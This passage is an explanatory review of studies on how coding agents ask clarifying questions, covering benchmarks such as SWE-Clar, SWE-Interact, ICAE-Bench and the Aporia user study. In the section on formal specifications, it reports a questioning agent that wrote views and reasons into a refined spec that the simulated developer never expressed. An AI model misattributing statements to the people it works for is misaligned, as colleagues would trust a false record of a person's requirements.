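The difference is too lopsided to be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 30 tasks only when it asked all its questions before coding, and 7 only when it could keep asking while coding. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the numbers were 29 and 3.

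*SWE-Clar* suggests that the agents got confused. When one long session mixes replies, old assumptions and code changes, an agent could mistake an assumption it has already dropped for a current requirement. The lower clarification scores fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, in which the agents started coding sooner because they could ask questions later, but then didn't ask them. The paper doesn't report how many questions the agents asked under each arrangement, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

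In either case the agents used the extra freedom badly, since they could have asked all their questions at the beginning. The test covered only two small models and one harness (the program that gives a model its tools and instructions), so GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 might handle the mixture better.

An agent may still benefit from asking questions after it has started. Both models did better with questions throughout than with none, 26% against 6% for one and 13% against 5% for the other. Better evidence on late answers comes from an experiment in which the agents couldn't ask questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from each task and inserted it later, at a fixed point in the agent's work, as a message from the user that might begin "By the way, I should have mentioned".

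Most of the tasks had nothing to do with programming, but 18 were incomplete versions of repairs to real software. For these, the table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Missing information | Never supplied | After 10% of the work | After 50% | After 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Rule or limit | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
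| Source of data | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

Work is measured as a percentage of the number of actions the model normally needed with full information. A fourth kind, background knowledge, had only 12 cases and gave erratic results.

On the programming tasks in the table, even an answer near the end was better than none, although Gulati and colleagues write in their summary that information supplied after the midpoint does more harm than none. Each row combines only 21 to 31 model-task pairs, so small differences mean little, and some tasks were so short that all the insertion points fell on the first action. The models are also older than those in SWE-Clar. Still, the overall pattern is plausible because code is usually easy to change. Late answers did cause some rework, with wasted actions rising from 0.7 to 10.4 as the message moved from 10% to 90% of the way through.

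The poor results in SWE-Clar's timing test therefore probably have more to do with how the agents managed a long, mixed session than with late answers. An agent that finds the column of deletion dates while writing the invoicing firm's export should still ask about deleted contacts.

### A user who objects to finished work

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, June 2026) models the user differently. Its 75 tasks come from three existing benchmarks that normally give the agent a full description. Here, the description goes to a simulated user, who opens with a short, vague request and approves almost any reasonable plan. Each time the agent presents its code, the user looks through the project's files and asks for one change, until the user is satisfied or the agent submits its work.

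The idea for this user comes from *SWE-chat*, the collection of real coding sessions. *SWE-chat* used a language model to sort the sessions by the user's behaviour. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal but corrects the agent's work in detail. Across all sessions, users responded to 45.7% of the agent's turns with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed.

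Nitpickers were also the largest group in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, but they accounted for only 36.7% of them. Raghavendra and colleagues used this kind of user for all 75 tasks. The people in SWE-chat are early adopters who agreed to make their sessions public, so other users may well behave differently.

All five models solved fewer tasks with this user than with the full description:

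| Model | Full description | Simulated user | Messages from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | 9.3 |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 8.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | 11.3 |

The second column of results averages two runs, one with Claude Opus 4.7 playing the user and one with GPT 5.5, and the last column gives the average number of exchanges in those runs. Opus 4.8 took about three times as many steps as it did with the full description, and the average cost per task rose from $5.09 to $11.80. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user could mention anything else.

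These results don't show whether a requirements interview would have helped, because the simulated user doesn't cooperate with one. Its instructions say "You do not want long clarification interviews" and tell it to hold back most details until the review. If the agent asks several unrelated questions at once, the user answers one or tells the agent to ask them one at a time. It typically replies "your call" to questions about how to build something.

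### Good plans and forgotten requirements

The agents had to write a plan before coding, so the researchers could measure how much of the full task the plan already covered. GPT 5.5 split each description into 6 to 18 small goals, with weights that added up to 100. For a function that converts durations, one goal was to convert "1m1s" to 61,000 milliseconds, and another was to reject negative values. A second model then checked which goals appeared in the plan, and later which appeared in each version of the code.

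In one task, the user wanted a library catalogue to recognise authors by their identifiers on other sites, so that imports would stop creating duplicates. GPT 5.5's plan scored 96 out of 100. It covered cases such as two identifiers belonging to different authors, where the import should stop with an error. Gemini 3.5 Flash's plan scored 19. It included the search by identifier but not how to merge new identifiers or handle conflicts.

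The user's opening message had mentioned both. Low plan coverage can therefore mean that an agent overlooked part of the request or that it failed to work out something the user hadn't said.

The strongest models' plans often covered more than 80% of the goals. Coverage fell in the first version of the code, partly because the checking model applied a looser standard to plans. After the user's corrections, GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 addressed over 90% of the goals on average. Yet they solved only about a fifth to a quarter of the tasks, because code can address a goal and still fail the tests for it.

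Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT 5.5 label the causes of 287 failed runs, with more than one label allowed per run. About a third of the labels were for technical mistakes in code whose purpose the agent had understood, another third were for forgotten requirements, and about 14% were for misunderstandings.

One forgotten requirement involved Kombu, a Python library for passing messages between programs. The user first asked that a program receive a notification when it lost its place as a queue's reader. Later, the user asked for a way to promote a different reader manually, with the same notification sent to the replaced reader. The agent added the promotion but left out the notification.

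The invoicing firm could have the same problem. Suppose the product manager says in the first hour that only the account owner may export data, and in the third hour asks for automatic monthly exports. An agent that has forgotten the earlier rule might let any employee schedule an export.

### How much of the fall comes from the simulated user

About 12% of the labels were for requirements that the simulated user never mentioned. In one task, the user asked for a function that takes a web address and a list of permitted sites, and the agent wrote it. The agent failed because the tests also called the function with only the address, which required a built-in list, and the agent had no way of knowing that it needed one. As in SWE-Clar, the tests depended on an interface that the user had to pass on exactly.

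Another comparison in the paper suggests a bigger problem. The researchers repeated the test with a neutral user, who has no instructions to hold anything back and tends to hand over the specification early. These are the results for the two strongest models, with Opus 4.7 playing both kinds of user:

| Model | Full description | Neutral user | Nitpicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% |
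| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% |

Opus 4.8 scored 28 points lower in the last column than in the first, and 21.4 points of that drop, about three-quarters, already appeared with the neutral user. For GPT 5.5, the share was more than four-fifths. The gradual release of requirements therefore seems to explain only a small part of the drop. The neutral user may have left out details when retelling the task or approved faulty work too readily. The extra planning, committing and reporting may also have hindered the agents. Each figure comes from only 75 runs, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap this large in both models.

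The choice of model to play the user mattered about as much as the user's personality. Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of the tasks when Opus 4.7 played the nitpicker and 30.7% when GPT 5.5 did. GPT 5.5 sent more messages and inspected the files more often, so the agent probably received a more complete set of requirements.

Real users don't behave quite like this either. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) had several simulators write the user's next reply in 89 recorded sessions. A judge model rated, from 0 to 100, how closely each reply resembled what the person had written. SWE-Interact's simulator scored 35.0, and Kim and colleagues' own simulator scored 53.2.

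They also had new agents redo the work with each simulator as the user. In 53.4% of these replays, SWE-Interact's simulator asked for something earlier than the person had. It asked for work the person had never requested, such as running the checks again, in 70.2% of replays, compared with 52.2% for the researchers' own simulator. The comparison favours their own simulator, and they had to adapt SWE-Interact's to sessions it wasn't designed for.

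### Clients who explain and users who react

The original Upwork conversations give some support to SWE-Clar's rule that all questions come before coding. Clients left many requirements out of their opening requests, but on average 69.2% of these came up in the first quarter of the conversation, measured by time.

The requirements may still have come up after coding began. A job with many milestones can last for months, and a client might see an early version within the first few weeks. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know when implementation began. Messages sent long after delivery, about payment for example, would also make the requirements appear earlier relative to the whole conversation. The researchers also excluded most design work, where people are especially likely to need to see something before they can say what is wrong with it.

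Both benchmarks can be realistic, because their users wait different lengths of time to see results. A client who expects to wait weeks for a freelancer's next version has good reason to explain the requirements early. A developer who can see an agent's code within minutes loses little by sending a vague request and correcting the result.

Real coding sessions contain both kinds of behaviour. Kim and colleagues looked for requests that users made only because of something that had happened during the session, such as a failing test. They found such requests in 23 of 58 sessions. The other 35 had none, even though every user had objected to something the agent did. An interview might have brought out at least some of the later requests in those sessions.

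The best agent for one kind of session may not be the best for the other. With simulated users based on these recordings, GPT-6 Sol came first of five models on the 35 tasks without such requests and fourth on the other 23, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 came fourth on the 35 and first on the 23. The groups are small and each model did each task only once, so these results aren't a good basis for choosing a model, but a team could try both kinds of session with the model it already has.

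In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) look for a middle way between an interview and a stream of objections. They rebuilt 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions. Their simulated user makes the original user's requests only when the agent's work calls for them. This stays closer to what people asked for, but it works badly when a new agent approaches the task differently. In 96.1% of the replays Kim and colleagues examined, the simulator at least once let the agent continue where the original user had stepped in.

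Before coding, the agent should ask the invoicing firm how large its largest account is. The bookkeeper is more likely to mention a preferred column order when somebody opens a sample file.

The agent should also ask about deleted contacts in the interview. SWE-Interact's simulated user might catch them in a review, because it has the full requirements and can read the agent's code, but the product manager would probably not notice them in the exported file.

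*SWE-Clar* recommends that agents update their record of the requirements, their plan and their checks whenever a new answer changes an assumption. This would also address the forgotten requirements in SWE-Interact. For example, if the rule about account owners has its own acceptance test, a monthly export that ignores the rule is more likely to fail before anyone uses it. Neither study tested whether agents that keep such a record do better.

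Neither study had people answer an agent's questions. The Upwork clients talked to human freelancers, and the developers in SWE-chat mostly used agents that rarely asked anything. Kim and colleagues showed 16 people how simulated versions of themselves had replied to new agents. The participants marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Some complained that their simulated version was too formal, or kept insisting on a point they would have let go.

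## Do more questions produce a better specification? A test on 189 formal specifications

The agents in SWE-Clar stopped asking questions while about half of the hidden requirements were still not fully explained, which suggests that they should have asked more. In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) let an agent ask up to three or up to ten questions before a model wrote a formal specification, in which every statement has an exact mathematical meaning. A computer can check such a specification directly, so the researchers could score it without building software from it. A language model answered all the questions.

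### Preconditions and postconditions

The specifications are written in Lean, a programming language also used for mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. The study's 189 small programming tasks come from *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025). Each task's specification has a precondition, which limits the inputs the function has to handle, and a postcondition, which defines how the output must relate to the input.

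One of their examples is a function that removes the number at position `k` from a list `s`, counting positions from 0. Slightly shortened, its specification is:

```lean
def removeElement_pre (s : Array Int) (k : Nat) : Prop :=
  k < s.size

def removeElement_post (s : Array Int) (k : Nat) (res : Array Int) : Prop :=
  res.size = s.size - 1 ∧
  (∀ i, i < k → res[i]! = s[i]!) ∧
  (∀ i, i < res.size → i ≥ k → res[i]! = s[i + 1]!)
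```

The precondition requires `k` to be a valid position in the list `s`. The postcondition requires the result to be one number shorter than `s`, with the numbers before position `k` unchanged and the numbers after it moved one place to the left. If `s` is [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and `k` is 2, the result [1, 2, 4, 5] meets all three conditions. [1, 2, 4] is too short, and [1, 2, 4, 4] has the wrong number at the end.

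A model can write a postcondition that is too loose and accepts wrong outputs, or one that is too strict and rejects correct ones. Without its last line, the postcondition above would accept [1, 2, 9, 9].

### Three questions, ten questions or none

Each interview in the study by Allaham and colleagues has four steps:

1. The questioning agent reads a description of the task, lists the decisions it considers open and asks about them one at a time. It can stop before it has used its budget.
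2. A simulated developer answers in at most three sentences. It has the reference solution, including the correct precondition and postcondition, but may not quote it or write Lean.
3. The questioning agent writes a refined description in English.
4. Another model translates this description into Lean, with one attempt.

For comparison, the translating model also worked from the original description, without an interview. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both the questioning agent and the developer, while four different models wrote the Lean. A specification passed only if it compiled, meaning that Lean accepted it as valid code, and then passed every check with right and wrong inputs and outputs. The table gives the pass rates, with the change in percentage points and its 95% confidence interval:

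| Model writing the Lean | No questions | Up to 3 questions | Up to 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7%: −2.6 (−10.1 to +4.8) | 56.1%: −4.2 (−12.2 to +3.7) |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6%: +6.3 (0.0 to +12.7) | 65.6%: +6.3 (0.0 to +12.7) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6%: +4.8 (−0.5 to +10.1) | 64.6%: +4.8 (−1.1 to +10.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0%: +0.5 (−5.8 to +6.9) | 60.3%: −3.2 (−10.6 to +4.2) |

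None of these results shows a clear effect, because every interval includes zero or starts at zero. GPT-5.6 comes closest with up to three questions, where 24 tasks went from failing to passing and 12 went from passing to failing. If each of those 36 tasks had been equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6.5% of the time.

Even this may overstate the certainty. Models write different specifications when they repeat a task, so some of the 36 tasks would probably have changed without an interview. The researchers ran each condition once, and their intervals don't cover this variation.

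The larger budget didn't raise the total for any of the four models. GPT-5.6 passed 124 tasks with either budget, though with the larger one it passed four more advanced tasks and four fewer basic ones. Claude Sonnet 5 did worst on the advanced tasks, passing ten fewer after interviews of up to ten questions than after none.

### Little was left to ask about

In SWE-Clar, an interview raised one model's success rate from 6% of tasks to 49%. The two studies' results most likely differ because the clients in SWE-Clar had left a lot out of their requests, whereas Ye and colleagues had rewritten short or ambiguous descriptions by hand to make them complete. Their descriptions have a median length of 110 words, for functions with a median of nine lines of code. A request such as "let customers export their data" gives an agent far less information.

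Most of the behaviour was already settled, so the agent often asked about the form of the specification. In one run that Allaham and colleagues print in full, the function finds the longest beginning that two lists of characters share, such as "ab" for "abc" and "abd". The agent asked whether the precondition should literally be "True", and whether to define "longest" by length or by a rule about all shared beginnings. Finally, it asked how many parts the postcondition should have and what each one was, and the simulated developer listed all five.

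That answer is close to an English translation of the reference solution. A product manager couldn't have given it, and most programmers couldn't either. The researchers allowed such answers because they wanted to measure how much of the information would remain after the later steps.

The run counts as a gain, but the specification the model wrote without questions may have been correct. Six of the checks on its postcondition came back as "unknown", which means the checking software could neither confirm nor refute them, and the benchmark treats an unknown as a failure. After the interview, the model wrote a version that the software could check. Some of the gains in the table may therefore come from wording that is easier to check, and the researchers don't estimate how many.

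The interview made a more useful difference for a function that averages two whole numbers, `a` and `b`. Without questions, GPT-5.6 wrote a postcondition that allowed a range:

a + b − 1 ≤ 2 × result ≤ a + b + 1

If `a` is 1 and `b` is 0, this postcondition accepts a result of 1, because 0 ≤ 2 ≤ 2. The reference solution rounds down and gives 0. The agent asked whether the postcondition should be a range or an exact division, and the developer wanted exact whole-number division. GPT-5.6 then wrote `result = (a + b) / 2`, which passed every check. The agent's question used technical terms, but it was about how the function should round, which a product manager could answer.

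### How a correct answer can lead to a worse specification

After the agent gets an answer, it has to add the answer to the English description, and another model has to translate that description into Lean. Details can get lost at either step.

One task asks for a function that picks the even numbers out of a list and keeps them in order. Without an interview, GPT-5.6 required the result to equal the filtered list exactly, and the specification passed. After an interview of up to three questions, it replaced this with rules about which numbers belong to the result and about the result being a sublist of the input. The new postcondition accepted a wrong output. Allaham and colleagues don't print the new rules, but these two, invented for illustration, would cause the same problem:

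- Every number in the result is even.
- The numbers in the result appear in the input in the same order.

The correct result satisfies both rules. For the input [1, 2, 3, 4, 6], that result is [2, 4, 6], but the rules also accept [2, 4] and even an empty list. A third rule, that every even number in the input must appear in the result, would reject both wrong results. It would still let the function reduce [2, 2] to [2], because it doesn't count copies.

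The same thing could happen to the invoicing firm. Suppose the agent asks about deleted contacts, and the product manager replies that they don't belong in the export. The agent writes "every contact in the file is an active contact". This is correct, but an export with no contacts would pass an acceptance test based on it. The spec also has to require that every active contact is in the file.

In another task, GPT-5.6 added helper functions to a specification that had passed without them, and the result no longer compiled. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to have had this problem more often. It wrote 162 specifications that compiled when it worked from the original descriptions, 147 after up to three questions and 145 after up to ten. Of those that compiled, 70%, 74% and 73% were correct, respectively. The interviews may have improved the content while making it harder to express in Lean, but the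 comparison is weak because different tasks compiled each time.

Compilation failures explain less of Claude Sonnet 5's decline at the larger budget. Three fewer of its specifications compiled, but 11 fewer of its postconditions passed the checks for accepting correct outputs.

The questioning agent can also add things that nobody told it. In the example with the shared beginning, the refined description gives easier proofs as the developer's reason for preferring one formulation. It also reports that the developer "had not previously considered" whether to state that only one result is possible. The printed conversation contains neither statement. They did no harm here, since the specification passed, but in an ordinary spec a colleague would take them for the developer's own views.

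Allaham and colleagues didn't score the English descriptions separately, so their results don't show which step loses more.

### Why the budgets don't measure the length of the interview

The agent asked an average of about 2.6 questions when allowed up to three, and about seven when allowed up to ten. It asked all three questions in 76% to 80% of tasks, but all ten in only 21% to 25%.

The agent also chose when to stop. It presumably asked more questions about tasks it found unclear, so simply comparing long interviews with short ones would partly compare hard tasks with easy ones. Allaham and colleagues suggest fixing the number of questions, or deciding at random after each answer whether to continue the interview.

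The agent also held a new interview for every condition. With a larger budget, it started over instead of adding questions to the shorter interview, so it may have asked different things from the start. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 therefore received different descriptions of the same task, and Claude Sonnet 5's poor result could come from the way it writes Lean or from less helpful interviews. The researchers could have distinguished between these explanations by saving one set of descriptions and giving it to all four models.

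They also didn't try a fixed list of general questions with the same simulated developer. Such a list might have done as well as the questions the agent chose.

### Sixteen questions for a whole project

*ICAE-Bench*, from July 2026, starts from requests that leave out much more. In each of its 480 tasks, an agent must rebuild an open-source project from a short description. For each task, the researchers wrote a full requirements document, averaging 6,764 tokens (words or pieces of words), based on how the original project behaves. They then cut it to a vague request of about 276 tokens and stored the missing details as prepared answers. For example, a request for a program that reads files might leave out some of the formats the program must accept.

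The agent can ask up to 16 questions. It can ask them while it codes, but it is instructed to clear things up first. The simulated user gives up to three prepared answers that match the question, or a standard reply if none match.

The agents uncovered 44% to 74% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best final result, with 38.2% of test cases passed. No model rebuilt more than 13 of the 480 projects fully correctly.

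On a subset of 50 smaller projects, *ICAE-Bench* compares these results with those of agents given the full document. Questioning closed only part of the gap, and the amount varied widely between models. The paper doesn't give a single overall percentage.

The researchers then removed the need to ask by adding every prepared answer to the end of the vague request. Four of the six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, still did worse than with the full document. Little information seems to have been missing, since GPT-5.5 had judged the request plus the prepared answers equivalent to the full document for all 50 projects. The main difference was that the full document describes each feature in one place, with examples, while the answers came as a list of fragments. This is a reason to work each answer into the relevant part of a spec, as Spec Kit's agent does, rather than only keeping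 a record of the conversation.

Next, the researchers changed the question budget for one model, GLM-5.1, on the same 50 projects:

| Question budget | Hidden requirements brought out | Test cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57.9% | 22.9% |
| 16 | 63.8% | 37.4% |
| 24 | 71.4% | 34.4% |

Each request had just over 20 gaps on average. With up to three answers per reply, 16 questions could in principle cover them all. When the agent could ask 24, more of its questions matched nothing (31.9%, up from 27.7%). *ICAE-Bench* attributes the lower pass rate to redundant answers and the extra work of fitting everything together.

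The improvement from 8 to 16 questions is large enough to take seriously, but the drop from 16 to 24 may well be noise. Having a different model play the user lowered GLM-5.1's pass rate from 37.4% to 27.4%, even though the agent uncovered more of the hidden requirements.

The form of the information mattered more than the number of questions. The prepared answers included example inputs with their expected outputs. When the researchers placed these examples in the project as files that the agent could run, GLM-5.1's pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, even though it uncovered slightly fewer requirements by asking questions. Some of the gain is unsurprising, because the examples were also among the test cases and showed the exact format the tests required. But the agent also did better on test cases it hadn't seen.

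The invoicing firm could do something similar by giving the agent a small sample account and the exact file its code should produce from that account. If the account includes a deleted contact, the agent can run its code to check whether it handles that contact correctly.

### Better questions within the same budget

Other studies also find that each additional question helps less than the last. In *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026), researchers trained coding models to work within a question budget, and each further question added less as the budget grew. One trained version solved about as many problems as the original model with roughly half the questions. When the original and another trained version both asked exactly one question, the trained version scored 7.1% higher, so it must have asked a better question or made better use of the answer.

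*Asking What Matters* (2026) reports a similar result for software engineering tasks. Success levelled off as agents asked more questions, and the user could answer a smaller share of them.

The same pattern appears outside coding. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) found that customer-service agents for airlines and shops succeeded in about 15% of tasks without questions and over 21% when allowed a moderate number, but allowing more brought no further gain or made results worse. For agents that search for information, *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) found that a second question helped every model and a third helped only some. The best model also changed with the number of questions allowed, so a ranking based on one question may not hold for three.

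These results don't support a single limit for all requests, such as Spec Kit's five questions. Three questions did as well as ten when the descriptions were nearly complete, but eight seem to have been too few for requests with about 20 gaps. The one-line request for an export is closer to the requests with many gaps.

Like Spec Kit's agent, the system in *CONTRA* drafts more questions than it asks. About four rounds of drafting find most of the important questions, along with many unnecessary ones. The system then removes questions that are irrelevant or whose answers wouldn't change how the code behaves, which moves the important ones up the list. For example, if the system can ask only five questions and one about deleted contacts is ninth on the list, removing four weaker questions ahead of it moves it to fifth, so it gets asked.

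## Aporia: fourteen programmers answer design questions

In almost every experiment so far, a language model has answered the agent's questions. Ten people answered ClarifyGPT's questions, but they worked from test cases they had been given. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (April 2026), Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues let people make the decisions. They built Aporia, an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code that asks yes/no questions about a feature before writing it, and had 14 programmers use both Aporia and Claude Code.

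### One question, one decision, one group of tests

The user starts by typing a goal. An agent reads the project and shows its questions as small bubbles in the editor. Clicking a bubble opens a panel with arguments for answering yes or no and links to the relevant code. The user can dismiss the question or answer it, with a comment if they like.

Every answer becomes an entry in the Decision Bank, a list that stays on the screen. The user can edit or withdraw entries and add decisions that Aporia didn't ask about. A second agent writes tests for each decision. When the user clicks "Implement plan", a third agent writes the code, and Aporia runs the tests on it. All three agents are copies of Claude Code.

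For the invoicing firm's export, one decision might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Should an export include contacts that the shop has deleted? |
| Argument for yes | The shop may want a complete backup. |
| Argument for no | A client may have asked the shop to remove the record. |
| Relevant code | The deletion date in the contacts table |
| Answer | No |
| Test | Delete a contact, run an export and check that the contact is not in the file. |

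An export that fetched every row of the contacts table would fail this test, even if nobody at the firm opened the test file. But the agent has to think of the question first, and Kasibatla and colleagues list missed questions among the risks of their approach.

### The choice hidden in "blind review"

Kasibatla and colleagues illustrate the tool with an invented conference organiser, Nikos, who wants to limit what each person can see in his web app for submitted papers. Single-blind review hides the reviewers' identities from authors, and double-blind review also hides the authors' identities from reviewers.

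Suppose an ordinary planning agent writes, somewhere in a long plan, that the app should hide reviewers' identities from authors to ensure blind review. This sounds right, so Nikos approves the plan. He has chosen single-blind review without realizing there were other options.

Aporia raises the same point as a question, "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" Having to answer reminds Nikos that he wants double-blind review, so he clicks "yes" and adds that requirement in a comment.

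The question contains no more information than the sentence in the plan, but it helps because Nikos has to stop at this point and respond. If he had clicked "yes" without a comment, he would still have got single-blind review. A second question, asking whether to hide authors' names from reviewers, would more safely reveal the requirement.

Aporia uses a yes/no format because an early version, tested in pilot sessions, made people write an answer to every question, which took too much effort. Seeing many questions at once overwhelmed them, and seeing too few left them waiting, so Aporia now shows five at a time, then follows them with more. One participant in the main study would have stopped thinking about the design after five or six points, but found that the later questions raised things worth considering.

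The pilot users also wanted to see how each question related to the code and had trouble matching decisions to the questions behind them. Kasibatla and colleagues added links to the code, reworded the Decision Bank entries to match the questions, and grouped the tests by decision.

### Two features, 25 minutes each

The 14 participants were six professional software engineers, six graduate students and two undergraduates, all of whom used AI coding agents at least a few times a week. They worked on a small conference app like the one in the example and built two features:

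- **Access control:** restrict which users can see which information about a paper.
- **Reviewer assignment:** show administrators a filtered and ranked list of people who could review a paper.

Each participant built one feature with Aporia and the other with Claude Code, with 25 minutes for each after a short tutorial. The researchers varied the order of the tools and the tasks. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a stronger model can't explain the results. Claude Code represented agents that write a plan for the user to review, and it asked questions only occasionally.

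The task descriptions didn't specify who should see what, or who counted as a suitable reviewer. Participants had to decide, which makes this a better test of questioning than an experiment with a fixed list of answers. Because the conference was imaginary, though, the study can show how people form preferences when an agent asks them questions, but not whether an agent finds out what somebody really needs.

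### Comparing descriptions with code

After each task, participants described the rules they had implemented, without access to the code or the app. For access control, the researchers turned each description into a grid of four kinds of user (administrators, authors, reviewers and unrelated users) and five kinds of information (the PDF, the paper's status, the authors' names, the reviewers' names and the reviews). Each of the 20 cells was one policy, such as "authors can see the reviews". The researchers then compared this grid with one they had filled in from the code. For reviewer assignment, they compared the description with the code on who could review a paper and how the app ranked the candidates.

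These examples come from two participants:

| Participant's description | What the code did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can't get papers by authors from their own university. | It enforced this rule. | Match |
| Unrelated users can see nothing. | It let unrelated users open the PDF. | Mismatch |
| No mention of how the app ranks reviewers | It listed them alphabetically. | Not described |

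Participants described about the same number of policies with both tools, averaging 10.9 with Aporia and 10.4 with Claude Code. The code contradicted 4.7% of the described policies with Aporia (about 0.5 per person) and 12.1% with Claude Code (about 1.25 per person). Participants also left out fewer of the code's policies with Aporia (1.7 against 2.6), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

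Kasibatla and colleagues report that mismatches were 79% less likely with Aporia (95% confidence interval 45% to 92%). The raw percentages give a smaller reduction, about 61%, because the 79% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for task and order. The model, as they describe it, doesn't account for differences between participants. One mistake can also produce several mismatches. For example, if the code had no check for unrelated users, "unrelated users can see nothing" would be wrong in five cells. The interval is therefore probably too narrow, though the direction of the result is plausible.

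### More decisions for about the same effort

Participants made 13.5 times as many decisions in reply to questions with Aporia as with Claude Code, mostly because Aporia asks questions constantly and Claude Code seldom does. The total number of decisions, including those participants raised themselves, is more informative, and it was 2.99 times as high with Aporia. But every "yes" counts as a decision, however little thought went into it. The researchers also had to divide participants' messages to Claude Code into decisions by hand, which they acknowledge involved some judgement.

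The extra decisions didn't noticeably add to the workload. Participants reported slightly less effort with Aporia (1.86 against 2.14) and slightly more frustration (1.79 against 1.43), but neither difference was significant. A study of 14 people could miss a moderate difference, and 25 minutes may be too short for question fatigue to set in.

Nine participants said that Aporia raised points they hadn't thought of. One had never used an app for managing papers and assumed that administrators reviewed everything. While working through the design, this participant concluded that anyone could be a reviewer, whether or not they were an administrator. This fits Goguen and Linde's view that requirements come out of conversation.

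Four participants found some of the questions irrelevant, and one of them complained that questions were sometimes too detailed and sometimes too obvious. Participants could also answer without much thought. One admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions, and added a rule excluding reviewers who had mentored or funded the authors, although the app had no data on either.

Participants also accepted plans without much thought. While describing their Claude Code design in the survey, one realized they had overlooked how the rules should change with a paper's status: "I was not careful enough to approve the plan." Seven participants expressed doubts of this kind after using Claude Code, and none did after using Aporia.

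Kasibatla and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were before and after they described their design. The two ratings were closely related when participants used Aporia (a correlation of 0.70) but not when they used Claude Code (0.26). With only fourteen participants, the gap could be due to chance. The doubts participants expressed are better evidence that some of them first thought about the design when they filled in the survey.

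### Questions, a list and tests all at once

Aporia differs from Claude Code in the questions it asks, the list of decisions it keeps and the tests it writes for each decision. The study can't separate the effects of these three differences.

The list alone could explain much of the result. Participants might have remembered their policies just as well if they had typed every entry themselves. They had to recall the policies after the session, and when using Aporia they had worked next to a tidy record of them. One participant reread every decision and put it into their own words while waiting for the code. Participants rated the Decision Bank 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness, higher than the questions (4.1) or the tests (3.3).

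The tests could also have reduced mismatches by correcting the code. The participant who wrote that unrelated users could see nothing understood the rule, but the code lacked a check on the PDF. A good test would have caught this, and fixing the code would have made the description correct without changing the participant's beliefs. Claude Code wrote tests for only five participants, and four of them had to ask for them. Kasibatla and colleagues interpret the lower rate of mismatches as a more accurate understanding of the code, but it could equally mean that the code matched the participants' decisions more closely.

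A follow-up study could give one group the list and the tests but no questions, and another group the questions without the tests. If the group without questions did as well as Aporia's users, teams could get most of the benefit from a well-kept list.

People can understand their software correctly even when it is badly designed, and the study's measures don't include an outside judgement of whether the policies suited a conference. A participant who let every author read everyone else's reviews, and said so in the survey, would have scored a match. A product manager who correctly reported that the export includes deleted contacts would have scored a match too.

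### Decisions made too early

Aporia collects decisions under one goal before it writes any code. This gave participants time to think, but three had trouble changing direction later, and two preferred the smoother flow of an ordinary agent. Kasibatla and colleagues call the problem premature commitment, a term for tools that force people to do things in a fixed order. If the product manager saw the first exported file and realized that the shops' accountants need one file per quarter, revising the goal in Aporia would be awkward.

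They suggest helping users to reconsider decisions. Aporia sometimes found a mistake in one of its own tests but left it alone in case a fix departed from what the user had meant. It could have asked the user instead. Participants were also unsure which questions to answer first, how their decisions were related and when they had made enough. Follow-up questions might help. If only the account owner may export data, for example, the agent could ask whether the same rule applies to scheduled exports.

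Many participants said they would use this kind of tool for critical work or when they were unsure what they wanted, and an ordinary agent for small edits or when they had clear goals. The researchers chose tasks with many open decisions, so the results don't apply to bug fixes. They also don't cover weeks of use, when the list grows long and some entries go out of date.

### Earlier tools: Pail and TiCoder

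*Beyond Code Generation* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Jun and colleagues, 2025) describes Pail, a programming tool that also asks questions and tracks decisions. Its side panel has separate lists of design questions, confirmed requirements, decisions that the model made without asking, and useful terms. Most entries come with a reason and two or three alternatives that the user can try with a click. For a children's reading game, Pail might ask which characters a six-year-old would like and suggest animals, superheroes or magical creatures.

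Eleven people used Pail to design small interactive programs. All of them found at least one alternative that they hadn't considered and that influenced their design, but they struggled to keep up with the changes to the code and the amount of information on the screen. The researchers had encouraged them to use the panel and had no comparison group, so we can't tell from the study how much such a tool helps. Aporia's single list is partly a response to Pail's four.

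An older approach asks people about tests. In 2024, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, introduced TiCoder, which generates several programs for a request and looks for a test that some pass and others fail. It asks the user whether the test is right and discards the programs that don't fit the answer. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a request to find the shared elements of two lists. By rejecting a test, the user shows that the result shouldn't contain duplicates, and TiCoder discards the programs that keep them.

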